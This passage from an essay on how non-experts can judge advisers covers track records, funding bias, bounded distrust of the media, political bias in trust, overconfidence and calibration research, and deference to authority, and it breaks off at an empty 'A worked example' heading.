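Political knowledge is of some use in forecasting. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, pointing out that other people did worse. Kahneman and Klein say that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Both could be right if the people who did worse knew less than someone who reads a good newspaper carefully. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond roughly that level improves forecasts very little.

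Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is impossible. Shorter forecasts are more promising. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced the superforecasters. Most of its questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could build a good record from easy questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years, or about 200 forecasts each. Records of this size can be a good guide to a forecaster's future accuracy. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, write that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

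Hardly any public commentator has such a record. Gardner and Tetlock suggest keeping running tallies of forecasters' accuracy and asking both sides in a policy debate to say in advance which results would show they were wrong.

### When there is no record

A novice can create a small record by asking questions whose answers are already known, as with the coloured balls. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a short test from the Forecasting Research Institute that predicts more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast in other settings (a correlation of at least 0.77). The test doesn't require waiting years for outcomes.

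Suitable questions are usually hard to find. The novice needs an answer key that the adviser hasn't seen, which is also a problem with the benchmarks that AI companies publish. Answers that everyone accepts come from the settled part of a field, but a novice most needs help when experts disagree. Both knee doctors could presumably name the ligaments of the knee. A test like this can expose a fraud, but it may not show which of two trained doctors is right. For that, the patient would do better to ask about the operation's record, meaning how patients who had it fared in trials compared with similar patients who did exercises.

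A novice can spot-check a source on a subject they already know. A plumber, for example, can use a newspaper's article about plumbing to judge the rest of the newspaper. Suppose reliable newspapers get such an article right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. A correct article then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1 in favour of the newspaper being reliable, but a wrong one counts 4 to 1 against it, so one wrong article outweighs three correct ones.

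This works best when the same process produced both answers, for example when the same editors checked both articles. It works less well for individual people, whose skill in one task often doesn't carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well commercially but not whether its shares are cheap. An accountant whose surgeon gets a tax question wrong learns almost nothing about how well the surgeon judges knees. The accountant learns more from whether the surgeon is willing to answer the question at all. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, typically refuse to give opinions outside their own field.

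## Interests, bias and shared politics

A surgeon's record may show that she is competent, but the patient also needs to know whether she will give honest advice. Guerrero treats competence and honesty as separate questions in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*. An expert may have reasons to mislead, and an adviser may be sincere but know nothing about the subject.

An expert can also be competent and sincere but still biased. Goldman notes that interests distort opinions in subtler ways than lying. A surgeon who has spent twenty years operating on knees may honestly overrate surgery, and a patient who looks for signs of lying will find none, because the surgeon believes what she says. The patient can more easily find out how the surgeon earns her living, and Goldman thinks an expert's interests are among the facts most accessible to a novice.

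### What funding does to conclusions

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Later research has found similar gaps. *Characteristics of Cost-effectiveness Studies for Oncology Drugs Approved in the United States* covers 254 analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their price. The odds of a favourable verdict were about 41 times as high for analyses funded by a drug company as for those with no funding, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 262.

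*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 studies with meat industry funding, 47 reached favourable conclusions and one reached an unfavourable one. Of the 367 without it, 38 were favourable and 225 unfavourable. Differences in study design and quality did not explain the gap. Only 33 of the 63 industry-funded studies declared a conflict of interest.

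The effect is much smaller in research on drugs and medical devices generally. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combined 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. The usual checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain this difference either. Perhaps the gap is wider for cost-effectiveness and nutrition because researchers in those fields have more choice about what to count and compare.

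This doesn't prove that funding causes the favourable conclusions, because companies might pay for studies of better products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker alone had funded, but in only one of three others.

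Oostrom found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation. If a company publishes only the trials in which its drug came out ahead, each can be reported honestly and together they can still give a false impression of the drug. A lawyer who consults five experts and calls only the one who supports the case creates the same problem for a jury.

### Advice against the adviser's interest

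A conflict of interest makes some of an adviser's statements weaker evidence and others stronger. The table uses invented figures for studies of a new drug, starting from a 50% chance that the drug works.

| Who paid | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Chance it works after a favourable study | Chance it works after an unfavourable study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
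| Manufacturer | 95% | 75% | 56% | 17% |

A drug manufacturer's favourable study of its own product is nearly worthless as evidence, because the company would probably have published one even if the drug didn't work. An unfavourable study from the manufacturer is stronger evidence than an unfavourable independent one, because a company rarely publishes bad news about its own drug unless the news is true. Similarly, a surgeon paid per operation who recommends exercises deserves more belief than a physiotherapist who gives the same advice.

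The novice has to identify the adviser's interest correctly, though. A surgeon on a fixed salary with a long waiting list may be glad to send a patient away. Advisers can also pretend to speak against their own interest. A salesman who talks a customer out of the most expensive model may be trying to win enough trust to sell the second most expensive.

Another approach is to make advisers share the consequences of their advice. Guerrero gives the example of Chinese airline officials who were responsible for preparing their company's computers for the year 2000 and were flying on one of its planes as the new year began. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has a reason to turn down hopeless cases, so the lawyer's willingness to take a case is some evidence that it is good.

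These arrangements discourage lying and carelessness, but they can't make an ignorant adviser right. The officials showed that they believed in their own work by being on the plane, and Jesty showed the same by scratching cowpox into the arms of his wife and children. But a faith healer who refuses medicine for his own child is also sincere, so sincerity doesn't prove that an adviser is right.

The expert's stake also has to depend on the right outcome, and on one the novice can observe. Guerrero notes that tying executives' pay to the share price has led some of them to commit fraud to raise the price. Doctors are liable for negligence, but often only another doctor can tell whether they were negligent.

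### When a whole field leans the same way

If one of two doctors owns a share of the clinic, the patient can discount that doctor's advice and rely more on the other's. But disclosing a financial incentive doesn't help the patient choose between surgeons if every surgeon in the country earns more by operating. Another surgeon's agreement may reflect the same incentive, and the surgeons who award the credentials have it too. Guerrero concludes that consensus among experts is reassuring about their motives only if they don't all have the same incentives. The patient could learn more from someone who is paid differently, such as a salaried doctor.

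Money is only one source of shared bias. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* describes a bias that enters earlier, because researchers are less likely to start projects that don't fit their funders' priorities. Reading every published paper would not show a novice what those projects might have found.

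Shared political views might have a similar effect, but this is hard to establish. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. The difference came from how the teams designed their analyses, so it could arise without anyone falsifying results.

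Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the result depends on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. The finding is therefore doubtful, but the method is still instructive because it works only if some teams hold the minority view. According to Heterodox Academy, the researchers in the experiment leaned strongly pro-immigration. If they had all held the same opinion, it could have distorted every estimate, and there would have been no estimates from people who disagreed to compare them with.

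### Bounded distrust

Novices can't ignore every biased source, because they would have few left. In *Bounded Distrust*, Scott Alexander argues that people can believe a biased source on matters it would not dare or bother to falsify. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News, a conservative American channel, and sees it report that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of a fleeing crowd. Alexander thinks the liberal should believe the report. Fox may slant its coverage, but it doesn't invent mass shootings, and a channel that did would face a giant scandal.

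The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022) that he also believes the report, and he gave several reasons that a novice can apply to other cases. The claim is specific, people would quickly find out if it were false, and being caught would hurt the channel more than the lie could help it. There is live footage, and the channel isn't in the habit of telling this kind of lie. The story is also a statement against interest, since it is unwelcome to a channel that opposes gun control.

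He then removes some of these reasons by supposing that there is no footage and that the report comes from MSNBC, a liberal channel that he thinks likes to describe incidents as mass shootings. He would still put the probability at about 95%, but would double-check if his life depended on it.

| Report | Does it suit the channel? | What a falsehood would require | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
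| Fox shows live footage of a shooting | No | Inventing an event and faking the footage | Almost completely |
| MSNBC reports a shooting without footage | Yes | Exaggerating a smaller incident | About 95% |
| Fox shows police naming a Saudi suspect | Yes | Faking a police press conference | Almost completely |
| Either channel hints at a motive before any arrest | Yes | Only a guess | Very little |

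Alexander applies the same reasoning to experts. He describes Swedish researchers who faced misconduct proceedings after finding that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes, and he thinks the academic establishment was punishing an unwelcome result. Even so, he has never heard experts flatly deny the result. Climate scientists, by contrast, have publicly stated that humans are warming the planet. He concludes that experts may obstruct inconvenient research but are much less likely to assert a clear, specific falsehood, so their explicit statements on climate are good evidence.

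Mowshowitz agrees that such rules exist but doubts Alexander's claim that "we all know where they are". He isn't sure himself, and says that confident people often disagree. He also thinks the rules have changed, and that Alexander's version describes the media of 1995 or perhaps 2015 better than the media of 2022. If Fox did fake the suspect's identity, he would expect Fox to call it a mistake and most people to forget within weeks. A source may also break a rule once, when the stakes are high enough to justify losing credibility.

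One of Alexander's own examples supports this objection. A *Washington Post* article suggested that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx and regularly read him. The evidence that Lincoln read Marx was that he read a newspaper that published Marx. Most of the article's statements were literally true, and Mowshowitz thought a careful reader could see through it. But he reports that Alexander wasn't confident he would have noticed the problem without seeing a rebuttal. Alexander is a practised reader, so a novice would probably miss it.

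Bounded distrust is therefore most useful for specific public claims that other people can check. It helps much less with a surgeon's private judgement that a knee "would benefit" from an operation, because nobody could easily prove that judgement false.

### When politics outweighs credentials

People who look for bias may end up choosing advisers who agree with them. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) reports three studies with a total of 2,482 Americans. In the first, 208 people rated political preferences as not very relevant to whether someone was an expert.

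In the second study, 498 people read short biographies of invented experts whose views they didn't know. They judged sensibly. Long research experience and a relevant degree each raised trust by slightly over half a standard deviation. A degree from a famous university and a large social media following each raised it by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

In the third study, 1,776 participants read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The author was either a medical graduate with long research experience or a mechanical engineer who had recently taken up the subject. The biography described the author as pro-choice, described the author as pro-life, or gave no view. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the engineer was 3.98 with no stated view and 5.05 when the engineer agreed with the participant. Average trust in the medical graduate was 4.92 with no stated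 view and 4.01 when the graduate disagreed with the participant.

The author's views accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in trust, and the author's qualifications for 7.5%. Güngör and colleagues found no evidence that either side of the abortion debate was more biased than the other. They chose abortion because people feel strongly about it, so qualifications may well matter more than politics on less contentious subjects.

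Participants weren't necessarily irrational. Abortion is partly a moral question, and someone might reasonably prefer an adviser who shares their values. A committed opponent may also choose evidence selectively, so distrusting such a person is a way to look for bias.

But that can't explain why agreeing with participants raised their trust in the engineer by more than a point. A committed ally has as much reason to select evidence as a committed opponent, so if participants had used politics only as a sign of bias, they should have trusted both less than an author with no stated view. Shared politics may be evidence of goodwill, but it can't make an engineering degree more relevant to abortion. Participants still rated an author's academic background as more relevant when the author agreed with them, though this effect was much smaller than the effect on trust.

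In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found a similar preference where values shouldn't matter. Participants thought politically like-minded people were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate.

A participant might answer that the pro-life view, for example, is correct, so anyone who holds it has shown good judgement. That is a fair argument for someone with independent grounds for the view, but it doesn't help a novice without them. If the novice picks an adviser for agreeing, the adviser will agree whether the view is true or false, so the agreement is no evidence for the view (its likelihood ratio is 1).

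### False evidence of motive

Conspiracy theories exploit the reasonable habit of trusting people less when they have a reason to deceive. Suppose someone believes that scientists would call a vaccine safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 5% of the time if it weren't. Starting from even odds, the scientists' assurance raises the probability that the vaccine is safe to 95%. Then a video persuades this person that the manufacturer has bribed the scientists, who would now call an unsafe vaccine safe 90% of the time. Starting from even odds again, the same assurance raises the probability to only 52%. The person has updated correctly, but on a false story about the scientists that provides no evidence about the vaccine itself.

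Such stories are easy to invent because almost every expert has some interest at stake. As Guerrero notes, people want reputation and influence as well as money. A motive alone is therefore weak evidence of deception. Fox would have liked the Yankee Stadium gunman to be a foreign terrorist, but to invent that story it would have had to fake a police press conference without getting caught.

Alexander thinks there is more than paranoia behind some people's distrust of everything. He imagines a government that predicts "good" harvests for five years while the harvests fail. Experienced listeners know that "good" means bad, and prepare. Others take the word literally, lose everything, and refuse to believe the government in the sixth year, when it truthfully promises a "glorious" harvest. Distrusting everything may be safer for them than believing everything, but it also leaves them easily exploited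 by anyone who offers to explain who is lying and why.

A novice can test a claim that experts have a motive to deceive by looking for people who would gain from exposing the deception. A vaccine manufacturer's competitors would profit from proving its product unsafe. The Soviet government had a strong motive to expose a faked Moon landing in 1969, but it never disputed the landing. Believers can always claim that the competitors or the Soviets were in on the plot, but each addition requires more people to act against their own interests and keep quiet.

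## Confidence and ease of explanation

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient with a bad knee that she definitely needs an operation, and another doctor says that exercises will probably be enough. Many patients would take the surgeon's confidence as a sign of greater knowledge, a rule of thumb that psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

The patient may also believe the surgeon because her explanation is easy to follow. She says the cartilage has torn, the loose piece catches in the joint, and she will trim it off. Novices can notice confidence and clarity without research, but an adviser who knows nothing can still sound confident and clear.

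### When confidence is good evidence

The confidence heuristic is reasonable if the adviser can tell knowledge from guesswork and doesn't gain by hiding the difference. Most people can tell them apart to some extent. *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) tested people's general knowledge and their memory as eyewitnesses. Participants were overconfident in both, but still more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones.

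Suppose a doctor says "I'm certain" about 60% of her correct diagnoses and 20% of her wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If 70% of her diagnoses are right overall, about 88% of those she calls certain are right. A colleague is also right 70% of the time, but he has noticed that patients like certainty, so he says "I'm certain" about 95% of his correct diagnoses and 90% of his wrong ones. His likelihood ratio is 1.06, and only 71% of the diagnoses he calls certain are right.

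Advisers can also be honest but bad at judging their own knowledge, and experience doesn't reliably help. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts' predictions are more accurate than novices' but also more precise, so the two groups are often equally overconfident. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies, although they seldom get prompt, clear feedback. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers were overconfident about the outcomes of their cases, and that more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated.

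Other people can also raise an adviser's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a hesitant eyewitness that they had clearly picked the right person from a lineup. The witness would then sound surer when next asked, and by the trial the jury would see an honest witness who was highly confident but wrong. A doctor may likewise sound surer after a colleague agrees with her.

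Fear of losing their reputation might keep advisers honest about how confident they are. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) treats a confident statement as a commitment. The speaker invites people to rely on it and accepts a greater loss of reputation if it turns out to be false. This deterrent works only if listeners discover mistakes and hold them against the speaker.

For example, suppose an adviser is wrong half the time. Each time they sound certain, they gain £100 of business, but each time a client discovers a confident mistake, they lose £1,000 of business. Faking certainty then pays as long as clients discover fewer than one in five of their mistakes.

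### Do listeners punish confident mistakes?

Early experiments gave conflicting results. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, there were 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but students thought the more confident one knew more and had been right more often.

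Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence could make a witness less credible. In one of the two experiments that Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a transcript of a theft trial. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some doubt. But in another version, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left the room, and students found the confident witness less credible than the doubtful one.

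In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness at first. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the unsure witness more credible.

These results support the calibration hypothesis, which holds that listeners trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy, and that overconfident advisers lose credibility once listeners see their mistakes. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, argue that people rely on confidence at first because they assume it is a valid sign of accuracy, and stop when they get evidence that it isn't.

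Listeners also consider whether the adviser had good grounds for being confident. *Speaker trustworthiness* gives the example of a witness who confidently misidentifies a passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Another names the right person, but security footage shows that he could not have seen the passenger's face. In the paper's experiments, good evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who turned out to be right. This is sensible, because a lucky guess is little evidence that the speaker's next answer will be right.

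### Guessing weights from photographs

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports two experiments on when confidence helps an adviser and when it hurts. In the first, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, dividing their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named one band and a level of confidence, and participants could revise their estimates. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

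Each participant had one of four types of fictional adviser, who was either confident or unsure and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unsure ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right and inaccurate ones were always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five, all advisers gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants got no feedback.

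The second experiment had 377 participants and only five photographs. Some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how credible participants rated the adviser on a five-point scale when feedback was free.

| Adviser's record | Average stated confidence | First experiment | Second experiment |
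|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Always right | 30% | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong | 95% | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Always wrong | 30% | 2.84 | 2.98 |

As the calibration hypothesis predicts, participants gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. They rated advisers who were right but unsure only slightly lower than those who were right and confident, and in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

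Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's. In the first experiment, they moved 84% of the way towards an adviser who had been right and 54% of the way towards one who had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no clear difference. In the second experiment, the effect of confidence depended on whether participants could see the adviser's record.

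| Feedback on accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unsure advisers could have been due to chance, and accuracy mattered much more (82% for accurate advisers and 53% for inaccurate ones). Without feedback, participants had no way to tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They followed confident advisers much more than unsure ones and rated them as more credible (3.54 against 3.20).

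When feedback cost a ticket, only 44% of participants ever bought any. About 53% of those with an unsure adviser did, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. On average, participants checked an unsure adviser on 32% of the photographs and a confident one on 13%. At that rate, the adviser in the earlier example would profit from faking certainty.

Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unsure one. Those who bought some moved about equally far towards both (67% and 68%). Buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways, though, so this doesn't prove that feedback removed the effect of confidence.

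Following the confident adviser was reasonable when there was no feedback, because participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and someone who is 95% sure normally deserves more weight than someone who is 30% sure. Declining to pay for feedback may have been sensible too. It arrived only after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs, and it cost half of the most a participant could earn on one photograph. But participants checked the confident advisers least, even though they relied on them most and an undetected mistake by those advisers would therefore have done the most harm.

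Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why Price and Stone's students still preferred an overconfident adviser after seeing the results. The students apparently had no money at stake and made no forecasts of their own, so they may have paid less attention. The two advisers also differed by only about 15 percentage points, which may have been too little for students to notice the overconfidence.

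Another reason is that the overconfident adviser usually looked better on individual stocks. Both advisers were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and the overconfident one always gave the more extreme forecast. To simplify, suppose one said 75% every time and the other 90%. The 90% forecasts are closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further from it on six. But the Brier score penalizes those six errors so heavily that the overconfident adviser scores worse overall, at 0.21 compared with 0.19. A student who counted which adviser had done better on each stock would have chosen the worse forecaster.

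### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) describes experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons that distinguish advisers who seem unsure ("I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win") from advisers who confidently give uncertain advice ("There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). Participants thought less of advisers who seemed unsure. They rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, except when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

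Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether people act on uncertain advice (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*). In 12 experiments, 17,615 people forecast sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's answers to a survey. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. For some, the guess came with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that two American football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total.

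The interval made participants more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 experiments, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven. The difference was also small. In the largest experiment, participants chose the model's forecast over their own 33% of the time with an interval and 30% without one. The model was more accurate than the participants, so most of them would have done better to follow it more often.

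In one experiment, adding an interval to a forecast did not help people recognise good advice. It had about the same effect on participants who received random forecasts as on the others. An interval makes an adviser look careful, but anyone can attach one to a guess. Intervals are more useful once there are enough results to check how often the answers fell inside them.

Some listeners distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants a test of whether they stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation made certainty plausible. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. This makes some sense, because a forecaster who says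 30% every day shows no knowledge of any particular day, but an adviser can easily fake variation too.

### Advisers who overstate their confidence

If listeners punish overconfidence, advisers should learn to be less overconfident. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant tested this with 216 online workers who predicted whether each of ten stocks would be above or below a given price the following month. Half kept their predictions private. The other half told a partner how confident they were, and earned a raffle ticket each time the partner then chose to pay to see the prediction.

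The partner was really an algorithm based on the choices of earlier participants. After the first round, confidence hurt advisers who had been wrong and didn't help those who had been right. Each extra percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the odds of being hired in the next round by 5%, so saying 90% instead of 70% cut them by nearly two thirds.

Participants were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 81%. Advisers were about a third of a standard deviation more overconfident than people who kept their predictions private, and they were still more overconfident in the tenth round. Private predictors became less overconfident after a mistake and advisers didn't, but the evidence for that difference was weak. Ten rounds may be too few for advisers to learn from a partner whose choices are partly random. Most doctors and lawyers get much slower feedback,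 so they may find it even harder to learn.

A second experiment tested whether advisers believed their own exaggerations. Van Zant had 362 people make five predictions as advisers and then repeat them in private, with a payment rule that rewarded honest confidence. Some stated the chance that they could accurately tell the partner what the stock would do, while others stated the chance that the stock would be above or below the price. People exaggerated their private confidence when asked about their own accuracy, but not detectably when asked about the stock. This suggests they exaggerated deliberately, to look competent.

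### Correcting for an adviser's usual confidence

A listener who knows that an adviser always exaggerates could subtract the exaggeration. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take confidence at face* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) gives the example of two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on the last maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. If Anna is now 90% sure that she can solve an equation and Emma is 70% sure, Anna's real chance is probably around 60% and Emma's around 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

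Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch pairs of fictional advisers guess which of two pictures showed a particular alien. Participants saw 120 guesses, each with the adviser's confidence and the right answer. They also saw regular summaries of both advisers' accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying only on the advisers, who now always disagreed.

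In one version, the advisers were equally accurate but one routinely understated their confidence. Participants should have favoured that adviser even when the adviser's stated confidence was up to 15 points lower, but they slightly favoured the other. In another version, one adviser routinely overstated their confidence, and participants should have subtracted 15 points from it. On average they subtracted nothing, although individuals varied widely.

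Inattention doesn't explain this, because when two advisers had the same average confidence but different accuracy, participants adjusted for the difference by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. They seem to have found it easier to use a record of accuracy than a record of exaggeration. The experiment was small, though, and the advisers had no motive to exaggerate. Listeners might be more careful with someone who has one, such as a salesman.

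Participants also adopted the confidence of whichever adviser they chose and practically ignored the other's. The knee patient who chose the surgeon's advice would then feel as certain as the surgeon, even if an equally good doctor was just as certain that the surgeon was wrong. Stanciu and Fiser suggest that overconfidence could grow this way as people pass advice on.

### Explanations that are easy to follow

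An easy explanation can make people overrate their own understanding. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues compared how laypeople responded to science articles written for the general public and to articles written for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. They were also less inclined to think they depended on experts.

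The study doesn't show that these readers believed more falsehoods, since a popular article can be accurate. Besides being easier to read than expert articles, popular ones often leave out the doubts about the method and disagreements with other research that would remind a reader that the question is hard. Without those reminders, a reader may feel able to judge the claim directly and stop asking whether the author is reliable.

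The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more general account in *The Seductions of Clarity*. People can't investigate forever, so they often treat the feeling that a matter has become clear as a signal that they have investigated enough. Nguyen argues that this makes them easy to manipulate, because someone who can create the feeling early can get them to stop before they notice what is wrong.

According to Nguyen, people who really understand a subject can more easily sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A manipulator, like the flat-Earther, isn't limited to the truth, and so can offer a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. Conspiracy theories, one of Nguyen's examples, let believers explain almost any event within seconds, and each new explanation feels like further proof.

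His other example is the simple numerical measures that large institutions use. A league table of surgeons' success rates would let the knee patient compare them instantly and justify the choice to anyone who asked. The table feels as if it settles the question, but it may not show which surgeons take the hardest cases or how many operations were necessary.

Nguyen's argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often clarity misleads people. Clear explanations are valuable, and a doctor who hides behind jargon deserves no extra trust. But good speakers and language models can explain a mistaken theory smoothly.

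The surgeon's account of the loose piece of cartilage seems complete, but it doesn't show whether the tear is causing the pain, and many people have torn cartilage without pain. The patient could ask what the explanation leaves out, or ask the other doctor to describe the same knee. If both accounts seem equally clear, the patient can't use clarity to choose between them.

### What to ask a confident adviser

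The patient can ask the surgeon what would change her mind. She might say she would cancel the operation if the patient could climb stairs without pain after six weeks of exercises, which the patient can check. If she says nothing would change her mind, the patient should worry that she would recommend the operation whether or not it was needed, which would give her advice a likelihood ratio of 1. A doctor can reasonably be almost certain, but she should still be able to describe evidence that would count against her recommendation.

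The question may not make the surgeon less overconfident. In *Insightful or Wishful*, asking some of the lawyers why they might not achieve their goals did not improve their calibration. The surgeon could also have a reassuring answer ready. The patient can test it by asking how often she has changed a recommendation for that reason, and how many of her recent patients she advised not to have surgery.

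Van Zant's second experiment suggests asking about the outcome ("What is the chance that my knee will be free of pain in a year?") rather than about the surgeon ("How sure are you that you're right?"). A question about the outcome gives the surgeon less reason to show off, and someone can later compare her answer with what happened. The patient should also ask for the chance of the same result with exercises alone. If the surgeon gives 80% for the operation and 75% for exercises, her confidence in the operation may be justified, but a difference of five percentage points is little reason to have it.

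It also helps to ask what the figure is based on. If a doctor says "I've followed up 200 patients like you," the patient can ask to see the evidence. "I've been doing this for twenty years" doesn't show how the doctor's patients fared. A patient with time to investigate only one doctor should choose the one whose advice they are about to follow, even if that doctor sounds too certain to need checking.

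## How far to defer to a better-informed source

Suppose the knee patient has looked into the surgeon's record and has good reason to think she is usually right about knees. After reading about torn cartilage, the patient thinks exercises would be enough, but the surgeon recommends an operation. Should the patient's reading count for anything?

Philosophers give two main answers. On the preemption view, a patient should let a surgeon's verdict replace their own reasons. On the total evidence view, the patient should weigh the verdict together with those reasons, even if the verdict nearly always outweighs them.

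### Preemption

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about authority over actions. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or afraid of a fine, but doesn't weigh these things when deciding whether to stop. Raz thought people normally have good reason to accept an authority if they would better act on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgement.

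In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends her extension of this account to belief. She thinks an authority's belief gives other people a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces their other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. In her view, people should treat someone as an authority if they judge, after careful reflection, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril says that even a thermometer or a GPS system can be an authority in this sense.

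The replaced reasons don't disappear. The patient still remembers the article about exercises, but doesn't let it affect their belief about the operation.

Being more likely than the listener to be right isn't enough to make someone an authority. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a student who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Copying Sue may be Al's best available method, but that doesn't justify him in believing what she says.

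### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns an investor who is deciding whether to sell some shares and has a financial expert's advice:

1. The expert makes fewer mistakes about such decisions than the investor does.
2. The investor knows nothing else that would show which of them is right this time.
3. If the investor gives the expert's verdict extra weight but doesn't always follow it, the investor will sometimes overrule the expert.
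4. Whenever the investor overrules the expert, the investor is back to their own, higher rate of mistakes.
5. So the investor can do as well as the expert only by following the expert every time.

Zagzebski applies the same argument to belief. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey describes the experiments Zagzebski cites in support. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the flashes, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if they can't predict which flashes will be red.

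### A worked example

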